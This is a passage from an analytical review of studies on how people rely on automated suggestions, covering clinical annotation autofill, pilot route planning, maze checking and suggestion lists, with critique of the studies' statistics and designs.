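The evidence on wrong spans is better in this respect. The five people who saw the unwanted boxes kept 33% of them on average, and nobody kept less than 16%. One box ran across two sentences ("medical conditions. Exam"), and two of the five people kept it. Another included the preposition in "of the superior segment branch", and three kept it. A third was around the word "sister". Nobody in the other groups marked any of these pieces of text, so the unaided rate was zero and the boxes account for every error.

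The paper describes people as "slightly less accurate" at removing wrong spans than wrong labels. That understates the difference between 33% for spans and 17% for labels, although the first figure is a mean for five people and the second is a median for everyone with autofill. The paper also says that people who trusted wrong spans tended to trust wrong labels, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But only five people saw the wrong spans, and in a sample that small, a rank correlation must be perfect to reach the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test. The link is a reasonable guess that needs testing in a larger sample.

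### Phrases the autofill left blank

Autofill's largest drawback was that people marked fewer of the items with no box. The median person with autofill marked 58% of these items, compared with 74% for the median person with lists only.

| Measure | Lists only | Lists and autofill |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly pre-filled items that people labelled correctly | 86% | Over 99% |
| Blank items that people marked | 74% | 58% |
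| Compound terms marked, among the blank items | 64% | 31% |
| Average change from the person's own Stage 1 recall on similar items | +4% | −12% |

For the last row, Levy and colleagues applied the autofill rule to the Stage 1 notes and picked out the items it would have left blank, to compare each person with their own earlier work, when no notes had boxes. People who had only lists improved a little, perhaps because the Stage 2 notes were easier. The autofill group got worse, and only one person in it improved. The size of a person's decline was not significantly correlated with their Stage 1 performance (rank correlation 0.25), so a team could not have avoided the problem by recruiting its best annotators.

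The two groups differed most on compound terms. Of the people given only lists, all three marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of people with autofill did. For "decompensated CHF", meaning heart failure that has worsened, the figures were 100% and 50%.

The labelling rule for compounds may have contributed to the lost recall. "Thrombus" needs its own span even within "RV thrombus", and the autofill had probably boxed it already because it is an ordinary vocabulary term. Someone who saw that box may have assumed the whole phrase was done. If so, some of the missed annotations came from people who noticed the clot but didn't draw a second, larger box around the full phrase. That would still be an error, but a less alarming one than overlooking the clot, and the paper's figures don't distinguish between the two.

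Total recall was slightly higher with autofill, and a rough calculation from the table suggests why. About 276 items had both a correct span and a correct label already filled in, using the lower 81% figure. Raising recall on those from 86% to 99% adds about 36 items, while lowering it from 74% to 58% on the 108 blank items loses about 17. This calculation mixes medians for slightly different measures and ignores the items with wrong labels. The result may suit a researcher who wants to know what is in a set of notes. It is less suitable for someone collecting data to train a model, since the blank items are the ones the model most needs to learn.

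### Time, confidence flags and what participants believed

Participants praised the autofill for speed, calling it "much faster" and "more efficient". The logs show a smaller benefit. When the pre-filled label was right, people took a median of 5 seconds to confirm it, compared with 7 seconds for people who chose the label themselves. When it was wrong, they took 5 seconds longer on average than people starting from scratch. If each right label saves 2 seconds and each wrong one costs 5, autofill breaks even when

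$$2p = 5(1-p), \quad \text{so } p \approx 71\%$$

where $p$ is the share of labels that are right. At the accuracy in this study, the total saving comes to about four or five minutes over three notes. The logs started timing only when a person highlighted a phrase or clicked a box, though, so they missed any time that autofill saved in finding phrases. The participants may have been right to feel that the work went faster.

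Working faster reduced accuracy. Some of the fastest people accepted boxes in under a second each. On video, they mainly worked through all the boxes first and then went back to scan the remaining text. The person with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median.

The confidence flags made no noticeable difference. About a third of the labels had a low-confidence flag, an exclamation mark on a red background, and 70% of those were right. The rest had a star, and 90% of those were right. The flags were therefore informative, and the low-confidence labels were at about the break-even point for time, so leaving them out would have had almost no effect on how long the labelling took. But people with flags accepted wrong labels about as often as people without them, and one participant admitted not paying "too much attention to the symbols". Levy and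 colleagues accept that a more prominent design might have worked better.

When asked in the exit survey about adding new annotations, everyone with autofill said it had made the remaining phrases easier to mark. One person wrote that they had "made sure to double check" for unmarked parts, but their recall on such items had fallen from 63% in Stage 1 to 37%. Another wrote that the boxes "freed up mental bandwidth" for the rest of the text, and their recall barely changed, from 63% to 62%.

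### Lists alone compared with lists plus autofill

These results do not show whether lists work better than autofill. Stage 2 compared lists alone with lists plus autofill. No group had autofill without lists, and no Stage 2 group worked without any aid. The platform would allow a test of autofill alone against lists alone, since pre-filled annotations and label recommendations are separate features in *PRAnCER*, the publicly released version.

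Autofill also did two steps for people, finding the phrase and choosing its label. Automating the first step seems to have done more harm, because people corrected most wrong labels but missed many phrases that autofill had not boxed. Levy and colleagues proposed a design with boxes but no labels, which would have tested this, but they did not run it.

The comparison group, which had lists only, contained just three people, so the median of 74% in the table is one person's score. Everyone did Stage 2 after Stage 1, on different notes and after four or five hours of similar work. Boredom alone could have lowered recall, and those three people are the only evidence of what would have happened without autofill.

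The statistical test behind the main result is also open to question. Levy and colleagues found that the change between stages differed for people with and without autofill (p = 0.01), using the Aligned Rank Transform. This method subtracts the estimated influence of the other factors from the data, ranks what is left and runs a standard analysis of variance on the ranks. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez ran simulations in which it produced far too many false positives when data were skewed or when some groups varied more than others. Missing data made it less accurate still. In one example, they simulated task times with no interaction between task difficulty and technique. The method gave p = 0.0017 for the interaction, while the analysis best suited to the data gave p = 0.10. They conclude that researchers should stop using the method, although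 others had found it reliable in earlier simulations.

Such a method is poorly suited to comparing recall scores from three people with those from about fourteen. The finding has support beyond the p-value, since all but one of the people with autofill failed to improve on their Stage 1 recall, and the gap on compound terms is large. A real loss of initiative is the most likely explanation, but its size is much less certain, and the 16-point gap may not recur in another group of annotators. The Stage 1 result on deleted labels is more secure, because the researchers also compared the groups in pairs with a simpler rank test and found that the reduced-list group did significantly worse than each of the others.

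### How risky are suggested labels?

Levy and colleagues conclude that there is "minimal downside" to recommending labels, whether the tool shows a list or a single prediction, but that tools should use pre-filled spans with caution. The caution about pre-filled spans is well supported, within the limits of the sample, but the conclusion about label suggestions is more favourable than the data justify.

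The full list lowered neither recall nor the number of phrases people marked, and people caught most wrong pre-filled labels. But people with the reduced list lost 23 points of recall on the items where it unexpectedly failed. The overall figure doesn't show this loss because the deleted items were only about a tenth of the total and the list helped elsewhere. A model may do little harm if it fails mostly on rare or private shorthand, where users expect it to fail, but could do much more with the same coverage if it fails on ordinary-looking terms.

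The study also does not show that a list and a single prediction are equally safe. The single prediction in Stage 2 was autofill, because the label was already selected inside a box, and no condition showed one label beside an empty field. People left 17% of wrong pre-filled labels unchanged in Stage 2 and did not search on 27% of the deleted items in Stage 1, but these figures don't show which format is safer because the notes, the items and the kinds of error differed between the stages.

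The setting further limits the conclusions. Mistakes did not affect patients, and participants might have been more careful if they had. The vocabulary also had 400,000 labels, so the ten suggestions were obviously not all the options. Levy and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows cancer. The same caution applies to a menu of twelve diagnoses, where people could easily mistake a list of ten for the full set.

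Better models have not solved the problem. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes the leading system on a public benchmark for finding clinical terms and linking them to SNOMED CT, the main vocabulary in Levy and colleagues' study. As of October 2026, it scored 0.5387 on a measure of overlap with the correct annotations, where 1 is a perfect match. The training notes cover only 6,595 of about 219,000 eligible concepts, and concepts missing from those notes remain the main source of error. An autofill built on this system would still be weakest on rare concepts, which need an attentive human reader.

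### Two later comparisons

A small study of policy experts found a similar loss of initiative in a different task. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics. The other two received a list of 22 topics from a language model, and transcripts in which the model had already highlighted and labelled passages. They mainly merged and deleted the model's topics, added few of their own, and ended up with 14 and 12.

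All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, and the model had missed five of them, including civil society advocacy and policing. As in the medical notes, the AI had taken over finding items as well as labelling them. Two people per group is too few to measure an effect, and the experts read different interviews, which may have contained different numbers of topics. The description of how they worked is more useful than the counts, because it shows that people treated the task as editing a list although they had been told to write one.

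By contrast, *Digital Registrar* (2026), a study of cancer pathology reports, found that pre-filled answers hardly changed two pathologists' agreement with each other. The pathologists corrected forms that a language model had filled in, and later completed 196 of the cases again without the model's answers. Of 93 comparisons across annotators, organs and fields, 72 showed no difference at all. The forms had fixed fields, so the pathologists did not have to decide what needed an answer, which may be why the pre-filled answers had so little effect. But agreement is a weak test of either kind of error, because two pathologists who accept the same wrong answer, or overlook the same missing one, still agree.

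## Why a complete suggestion can stop people looking further

The clinicians who marked fewer phrases once autofill had boxed others may simply have been tired. But there is also a general argument for expecting people to look less when an aid hands them a finished answer:

1. A complete answer removes the need to produce one.
2. Producing an answer exposes people to information they would not otherwise examine.
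3. Checking an answer costs effort, and accepting it is cheap.
4. Therefore, people let more errors and omissions through when an aid gives them complete answers.

All three premises are plausible, but each has exceptions. Some of the most detailed evidence for and against them comes from pilots choosing routes around bad weather.

### Three ways to plan a route

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plans exactly, because storms move, traffic builds up and airports close. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested a program that helps pilots choose a new route in the air. Thirty commercial pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and ten used each of three versions. Every version displayed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the time and fuel a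 route would need. The versions differed in who came up with the route:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, a complete route was on the screen from the start, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The pilot could accept it, keep the original plan or use either of the other tools.

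The pilots thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order. The automatic route was a single suggestion rather than autofill, because it appeared next to the original plan and the pilot had to pick one of the two. The program produced and chose the route it suggested, while the comparison group did both by hand with the help of the program's fuel and time figures.

| Case and outcome | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
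|---|---|---|---|
| 1: took the program's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: took the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: worked out routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: took the program's northern route or one like it | 5 | 5 | 7 |
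| 4: worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Do people stop producing their own answers?

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went round the north side, but six in the sketching group worked out at least two specific routes before choosing, compared with one in each of the other groups. Half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes, the fixed airways that connect navigation points, so they accepted a path without seeing which others were open.

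Pilots who had to ask for a route behaved much like those who got one without asking, and nine out of ten in each group accepted the route. This suggests the effect came from seeing a finished route, whether or not the pilot had asked for it.

However, people who are given an answer may still look for others. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, significantly more than in the other groups. The pattern in Case 4 was similar but not significant. The pilots may have looked further in Case 3 because, unlike Case 1, it had no obvious answer. Sketching is also slow, so a pilot who has drawn one workable route has a reason to stop, while a pilot who starts with a route can spend that time on an alternative.

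### What people notice while producing an answer

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), the journal account of the experiment, explains how sketching a route changed what the pilots thought about in Case 1. A pilot sketching a route has to choose it one leg at a time. At one point north of the storm, the next leg could turn south towards the destination or continue east. The pilots zoomed in to decide, and saw that turning there would take them close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted. Six of the ten pilots chose a wider route.

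Most pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather, and didn't mention the forecast being wrong. Both routes were reasonable, so the sketching group gained a margin of safety here rather than avoiding an error.

The premise that producing an answer exposes people to more information is somewhat too broad, though. In Case 1, nine pilots in the sketching group looked at the radar and seven at the winds, compared with nine and six in the automatic group. Sketching led pilots to look at the same weather close up, with a particular decision to make, rather than to open many more kinds of display.

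The evidence for what the pilots were thinking is also weaker than the route counts. It comes from what they said aloud, and someone who accepts a route in a minute says less than someone who spends ten minutes drawing one, so a pilot may have considered the uncertainty silently. Still, the wider routes are hard to explain unless the pilots who sketched them trusted the forecast less.

Layton and colleagues missed the same thing. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not foreseen that this would affect Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group.

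Case 2 had the opposite result. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, so that detour looked shorter, but the two detours were nearly the same length and the winds favoured the northern one. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with only one of the other 20, a significant difference. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

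Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display. Sketching a route leg by leg focused their attention on the edges of storms but did not prompt them to check the wind. Only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group looked at the winds, but nine of the ten went north because the program routed them that way. Despite using less information, the constraints group made better choices than the sketching group.

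This is a real advantage for complete suggestions, but it may be partly luck. As Smith and colleagues describe it, the program searched for the shortest route that met the limits and used the winds only to calculate altitudes, times and fuel. The two detours were almost equal in length, so a slightly different storm could have sent everyone south.

### The poor route in Case 3

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the automatic suggestion would be bad. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some far too tall to fly over. The program treated the forecast as certain and, with its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program found a better route to the west.

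One pilot in the sketching group took the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. According to the NASA report's summary, one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. Neither account reports a significance test for this difference, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.30. The result is better evidence of how pilots can come to accept a bad suggestion than of how often they will.

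Several pilots in the automatic group saw the suggested eastern route and then came up with a western route of their own. They rejected it after finding moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They couldn't think of another option, so they went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it grew. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

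This is why Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label. The pilots had looked for an alternative and evaluated it, whereas the label implies that they accepted whatever the computer offered. Their mistake was to reject the alternative on a single criterion and then accept the suggestion without a similar test. The label also gives designers little guidance, because a warning to trust the program less might have made the pilots produce a second route, which nearly all of them did anyway.

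The more detailed explanation supports other remedies. The program could show the best route on each side of the storms, so that the pilot has to compare them, or alert the pilot when a route passes close to a developing storm. Layton and colleagues add that pilots might then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

They are equally doubtful about the opposite remedy, making people do more of the work to keep them involved. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had drawn it himself. He picked the safest-looking next leg at each navigation point and ended up between the two storms without ever comparing the eastern and western routes. Another sketching pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots also mistakenly planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map instead of the current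 one, apparently without realising which they were looking at.

"Overreliance" is still a fair name for the number of wrong suggestions people accept, but it doesn't explain why they accept them. The word would cover both Case 1, where pilots with a ready-made route hardly explored at all, and Case 3, where most of them did explore.

In Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern route was shorter and saved about 2% of the fuel, but it lay in the direction the storm was moving. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose it, compared with five in each of the other groups. This isn't evidence of over-acceptance, because the trend is weak and pilots reasonably disagreed about whether the fuel saving was worth the risk.

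Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and amend flights from the ground. The researchers asked when computer-generated routes influence a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how the dispatcher's thinking changes. The abstract gives no results, so there are no dispatcher counts to add to the pilots' figures.

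### The price of checking

Accepting an answer can take one click, while checking it can take as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, though not always consciously. They point out that people rarely send an auto-reply to an important email from their boss. If they are right, designers can reduce over-acceptance by making answers easier to check or errors more consequential, so it is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

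They tested this with online participants, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested one exit and was right about 80% of the time. Participants were given the four exits, so they did not have to find the options themselves. For some participants, the tool also drew the AI's path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following it.

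The results mostly followed the price of checking:

- With only the AI's answer to go on, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones.
- The drawn path reduced over-acceptance in the hardest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most work. It made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes.
- A path written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow. People who had it accepted more wrong answers than people with the drawn path, and about as many as people with no explanation.
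- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- In the hardest mazes, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

$$q \times d \times v > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check will catch and correct the error, $v$ is the value of getting the answer right and $c$ is the cost of the check. The AI was wrong on about one training maze in five. If participants expected that to continue, a perfect check was worth 10 cents at the higher rate of pay and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. It would be surprising if they had worked equally hard for both.

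The finding about difficulty is weaker than the others because no group did the same mazes without the AI. Harder mazes produce more ordinary mistakes, and someone guessing at random would match the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time. The comparisons between explanations and between bonuses avoid most of this problem because the difficulty stayed the same.

Checking a path through a maze is also unusually conclusive, because the line either crosses a wall or it doesn't. Checking a storm forecast or the meaning of an ambiguous abbreviation gives no such proof. For these tasks, $d$ in the inequality may be so low that making the check quicker achieves little.

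The inequality also implies that as AI improves and $q$ falls, checking becomes less worthwhile, so sensible people will check less and may let through a larger share of the remaining errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test this, since they held the AI's accuracy roughly constant.

Checking for omissions takes even more effort than checking labels, because most of the unboxed text an annotator has to read needs no label. If people check less when checking takes more effort, autofill should reduce initiative more than it reduces the accuracy of the filled-in labels. This is roughly what happened with the clinicians. The maze experiments can't confirm this prediction because every maze came with a question and an answer, so there was nothing to overlook.

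In Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment, pilots did a good deal of extra work and still accepted the poor route. This may fit the explanation that people avoid the effort of checking, because the checks they made were the easy ones. The program summed up the turbulence on each leg in a single word, whereas judging how two storms might develop took thought and experience. The pilots may have been saving effort on the part of the check that mattered most. That is only one interpretation, and the experiment did not vary how much effort checking took.

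### Defaults and anchoring

People may also keep a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with the effort of checking it. One is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever happens if one does nothing. Autofill creates a default in the strict sense when the tool records an unedited suggestion as the person's own answer.

A pilot who did nothing in the flight-planning program would have stayed on the original route, so the program's suggestion did not have the advantage of being the default. Layton and colleagues say that pilots accepted the eastern route "by default", meaning that it was the option left after the pilots had rejected the alternative. Neither the pilot nor the maze experiments compared autofill with a single suggestion, which would be needed to isolate a true default effect.

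Another possible reason is anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer she sees, even after she has reason to doubt it. Some designs ask for her own judgement first, partly to avoid this. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention anchoring as an alternative to their own explanation, and the blue paths suggest that it has limits, since nobody kept a plainly wrong answer. However, a person can only accept or reject a maze exit as a whole, whereas she can reject a more complex suggestion and still keep part of it.

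Something like this happened in a helicopter simulator at Delft University of Technology. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight pilots fly between targets while avoiding areas of bad weather. Each pilot used three displays:

- a plain map of the targets and the weather
- the same map with one complete path drawn on it
- the map with all the safe turning points shaded, and ellipses marking how much distance each would add

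The shaded display shows what is possible without ranking it, so it is not a ranked option list. Both aids considered only paths with a single turn, and the researchers set up two situations that this design couldn't handle. In one, the shortest path ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map but the aid's calculations ignored it, so the suggested path ran straight through it.

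| Situation | Plain map | Possible paths | Suggested path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route through a gap | 8 of 8 chose best | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| New weather the aid ignored | 6 of 8 chose best | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The difference was significant for the gap. For the new weather it was not, once the researchers had corrected for running several tests.

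The pilots did just as well with the plain map as with the shaded display of possible paths. So the experiment is evidence that a complete suggestion can do harm, but not that showing people the range of options is better than showing them none. Some pilots found the shaded display hard to learn and said it made them do too much.

The new weather is the more interesting case for anchoring because the pilots could see that the suggested path was wrong and had to be changed. Half of them still went round the weather on the side the path had pointed to, although that was now the longer way. Friesen and colleagues suggest that seeing the path had primed them. They also suggest that the pilots may have been saving effort, because they wanted the first workable route and could find one most quickly by slightly changing the path already drawn. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although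 the pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

Either way, an over-acceptance rate could miss the effect. A pilot who abandons the drawn path but keeps its direction has technically rejected the suggestion, yet the suggestion has still led to a worse route. The same could happen when an annotator replaces a wrong label with a closely related one that is also wrong.

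The pilots preferred the suggested path overall, and their approval stayed high even when new weather had made it wrong. They had some reason to prefer it. Over the whole course without new weather, no pilot using the suggestion overestimated how far their fuel would take them, while pilots made four such errors with the plain map and five with the possible paths. But most seemed unaware that the suggestion had also led them to worse routes, and a pilot who never notices a gap between two storms has no reason to rate the display lower for suggesting a path around them.

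## One suggestion or a list of several

A single bad suggestion can mislead people. Showing several can help, because the right answer is more likely to be somewhere in a list of ten than at the top of it. How much this helps depends on how well people choose from the list and what they do when the right answer is missing.

### A four-term model

A simple model separates these effects:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c \cdot s + (1 - c) \cdot q \cdot f$$

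Here $c$ is coverage, and $s$ is the chance that a person picks the right option when it is on display. When it is missing, $q$ is the chance that she searches for another answer and $f$ is the chance that her search succeeds. With invented values, one suggestion and a list of ten can come out level:

| Format | $c$ | $s$ | $q$ | $f$ | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.794 |
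| Ten options | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.793 |

The list contains the right answer in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for a single suggestion, but the person is right no more often with the list. If she chose and searched as well as she does with one suggestion, she would be right in 91.1% of cases. Choosing less well accounts for 9 percentage points of the shortfall. Searching less accounts for only 2.8 points because the list omits the right answer in just 10% of cases, though in those cases her success rate halves from 56% to 28%.

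The model also implies that when an option added to the list is the right answer, it helps only if people pick it more often than they would have found it by searching. If searching works 56% of the time and people pick the added option half the time, adding it lowers accuracy on those cases.

The invented values slightly favor the list. An item that a model gets wrong with all ten guesses is usually harder than one it gets wrong with only the first, so $f$ should normally be lower for a list.

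An experiment with a paper-style checklist supplies some real values. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for three of the patients. They were right in 75% of cases when the list included it and 43% when it didn't, so their expected accuracy at any coverage is

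$$0.75c + 0.43(1-c) = 0.43 + 0.32c$$

Students with no list were right in 49% of cases. But students with the list were also told to write down every diagnosis they considered, so the fairer comparison is with a group given only that instruction, which was right in 53% of cases. Compared with that group, the list improves accuracy if it includes the right diagnosis in more than about 31% of cases. The true threshold could be lower, because the list's apparent harm when it lacked the right diagnosis was not statistically significant.

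An incomplete list also did not stop the students from thinking of other diagnoses. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, they still wrote it among their own candidates in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for the group given only the instruction. They also ordered about as many tests as that group. However, they knew the list might be incomplete, and it was the same for every patient. An AI's list is specific to the case, so people may reasonably take an omission as a sign that the missing answer is unlikely.

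*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) gives some evidence that an AI's list displaces people's own ideas. The trial asked doctors for up to three diagnoses per written case. Doctors who saw an AI's list gave more diagnoses that matched the AI's, but almost the same number overall, filling in 92.8% of the answer boxes compared with 91.9% without the list.

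### Labelling images with one prediction or many

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared one suggestion with longer lists on a much larger scale. Its 600 online participants each labelled 16 photographs from a menu of 1,000 labels, earning 25 cents for each correct label. A quarter of them had no aid. The others saw either the AI's top prediction, its top ten, or a prediction set, which is a list that gets longer when the model is less certain.

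Everyone could type a label, search by keyword or browse a tree of categories. The AI only suggested labels, and people entered the answer themselves, so the top prediction was a single suggestion rather than autofill. The single prediction and the list of ten came with the AI's confidence scores, but the prediction set did not.

Four of each person's images were ordinary photographs. The other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the images the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues classed images as easy or hard by how well the model handled them, so a "hard" image could still be easy for a person.

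| Accuracy (%) | No aid | One prediction | Ten predictions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Ordinary images | 53 | 74 | 76 | 73 |
| Distorted images | 38 | 59 | 59 | 63 |
| Distorted, easy | – | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 24 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52 | 41 | 30 | 51 |

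Each aid raised overall accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but accuracy differed little between them. Weighted by how often people saw each type of image, coverage was about 58% for one prediction, 77% for ten and 95% for the prediction set. Going from one prediction to ten raised coverage by 19 points and accuracy by one point.

The easy distorted images help explain why. The AI's first choice was right for all of them, so coverage was 100% in every format and accuracy directly measures $s$. Accuracy fell from 90% with one prediction to 86% with ten and 80% with the prediction set. Extra options could only distract people on these images, although some of the drop for the prediction set may be due to its lack of confidence scores.

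People did better with longer lists when the AI's first choice was often wrong. On the hard ordinary images with shorter sets, averaging eight labels, the top prediction was right 40% of the time. People with the prediction set scored 74%, compared with 65% for those with ten predictions and 56% for those with one. On the hard ordinary images with longer sets, averaging about 52 labels, the prediction-set group scored 53%, though coverage was 90%. Those images may also have been harder for people, so the longer lists may not have caused the lower score.

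People gave many wrong answers while the right label was on the screen. In discussing the ordinary images, Zhang and colleagues report that the correct label was displayed for 80% of the wrong answers given with ten predictions and 60% of those given with the prediction set. Their coverage figures imply higher shares. The prediction set lacked the right label for only two of the 40 ordinary images, but people with it got 27% of their answers wrong. If the images appeared about equally often, the right label was displayed for at least four-fifths of those errors.

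### Which group searched further?

People shown one prediction were the most likely to look for labels beyond the AI's suggestions. About 60% of them described using the category tree to find a better match, compared with 23% of people shown ten predictions and 28% of people shown the prediction set. On the four ordinary images, 39% of the single-prediction group used only the AI's labels, compared with 95% of the ten-prediction group and 90% of the prediction-set group. These results count against the view that lists always preserve people's initiative.

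But the single prediction was also wrong more often, so people had more reason to search. The coverage figures allow a rough correction for this. A person with perfect judgement would have stuck to the single prediction on all four ordinary images only about 20% of the time, because at least one of the four was usually wrong. The figure is 90% for ten predictions and 81% for the prediction set. After this correction, the large difference between the groups mostly disappears, and each group stayed with the AI's labels somewhat more than it should have.

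The distorted images are better evidence that lists reduced searching. Each person saw three hard images from the longer-set group, and the list of ten contained the right label for only two of the ten images in that group. Everyone shown ten predictions therefore saw at least one list without the right answer, yet 25% of them never answered from outside the list on any distorted image. In the single-prediction group, only 3% never gave an answer other than the AI's label, though that group had more wrong predictions to react to.

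The last row of the table removes most of that imbalance. On those ten images, the single prediction was right for one and the list of ten contained the right label for two, so the AI failed both groups about equally often. People shown one prediction still scored higher, at 41% compared with 30% for people shown ten.

The model can turn these scores into an estimate of how often people recovered when the answer was missing. If they picked a correct label as reliably as they did on the easy distorted images, then

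$$q \cdot f \approx \frac{0.409 - 0.1 \times 0.896}{0.9} \approx 0.35 \quad \text{(one prediction)}$$

$$q \cdot f \approx \frac{0.301 - 0.2 \times 0.857}{0.8} \approx 0.16 \quad \text{(ten predictions)}$$

The second figure is probably too low, because a correct label is harder to recognise on a hard image. If people picked it only half the time, the estimate rises to 0.25, still well below 0.35. Without any aid, people got 52% of these images right. Both aids did harm here, and the list did more harm, but ten images are a small sample. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why unaided people did so well on them.

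The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study usually searched when their ten-label lists failed in a predictable way. One plausible reason for the difference is that a clinician who knows what "carbo" means can see that none of the ten labels fits. Someone looking at a badly blurred image of an animal can't rule out ten species so easily, and will probably find one that looks close enough. If so, $q$ depends less on the list's length than on whether people can recognise that the list has failed.

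Participants' valuations didn't reflect these results. To use the same display again, they offered to pay an average of $1.70 for one prediction, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for the prediction set. The aids had raised average earnings by $0.86 to $0.98, with the prediction set raising them the most.

### Position bias

People don't give every option in a list the same attention. Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues (2014), in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, tracked the eyes of 25 people as they used the suggestions below a search box. The researchers shuffled the suggestions at random for about half of the searches.

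When suggestions appeared in the search engine's normal order, people looked at the top one for an average of 555 milliseconds and the bottom one for 24. When the order was random, they still looked at the top one for 524 milliseconds. They used it in 16.9% of searches, compared with 16.3% when it was the engine's best guess, so position seems to have influenced them more than quality. None of them noticed the shuffling, but they visited about 17% more result pages per task, which suggests their searches were less effective.

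People don't always choose what they look at most, however. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, another eye-tracking study, with 25 participants, rearranged the results on search pages. Position influenced what people looked at more than relevance did, but relevance determined what they clicked. People can judge a web result by its title and excerpt, whereas a search suggestion is only a few words long and picking the wrong one does little harm.

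People can't choose an option they haven't seen, however carefully they choose. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people took longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page, partly because they rarely looked that far down. Sanderson, Thomas and Trippas (2026) found that attention still concentrated at the top left of newer search pages that showed an AI-written answer above the ranked results.

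Position bias matters for the four-term model because all the coverage that a list adds comes from its lower positions. Suppose that in 100 cases the right answer is at the top of the list in 60 and further down in 30. If people pick it 95% of the time at the top and 65% of the time lower down, the average across those 90 cases is 85%, the value of $s$ in the invented example. The average is below 95% only because people are less likely to choose the right answer when it is lower down.

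The same split explains why the two formats did equally well. With one suggestion, people would have found the answer in about 17 of those 30 cases by searching, and with the list they pick it in 19 or 20. The last ten cases cancel that gain of nearly three, because people search less with the list and find about three fewer answers.

Some bias toward the top option is sensible when the ranking is good, since that option is the most likely to be correct. The bias becomes a problem when the ranking is poor or the case is unusual. Randomising the order would reveal the bias in an experiment, but in a working tool it would throw away useful information.

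### One computer diagnosis or four

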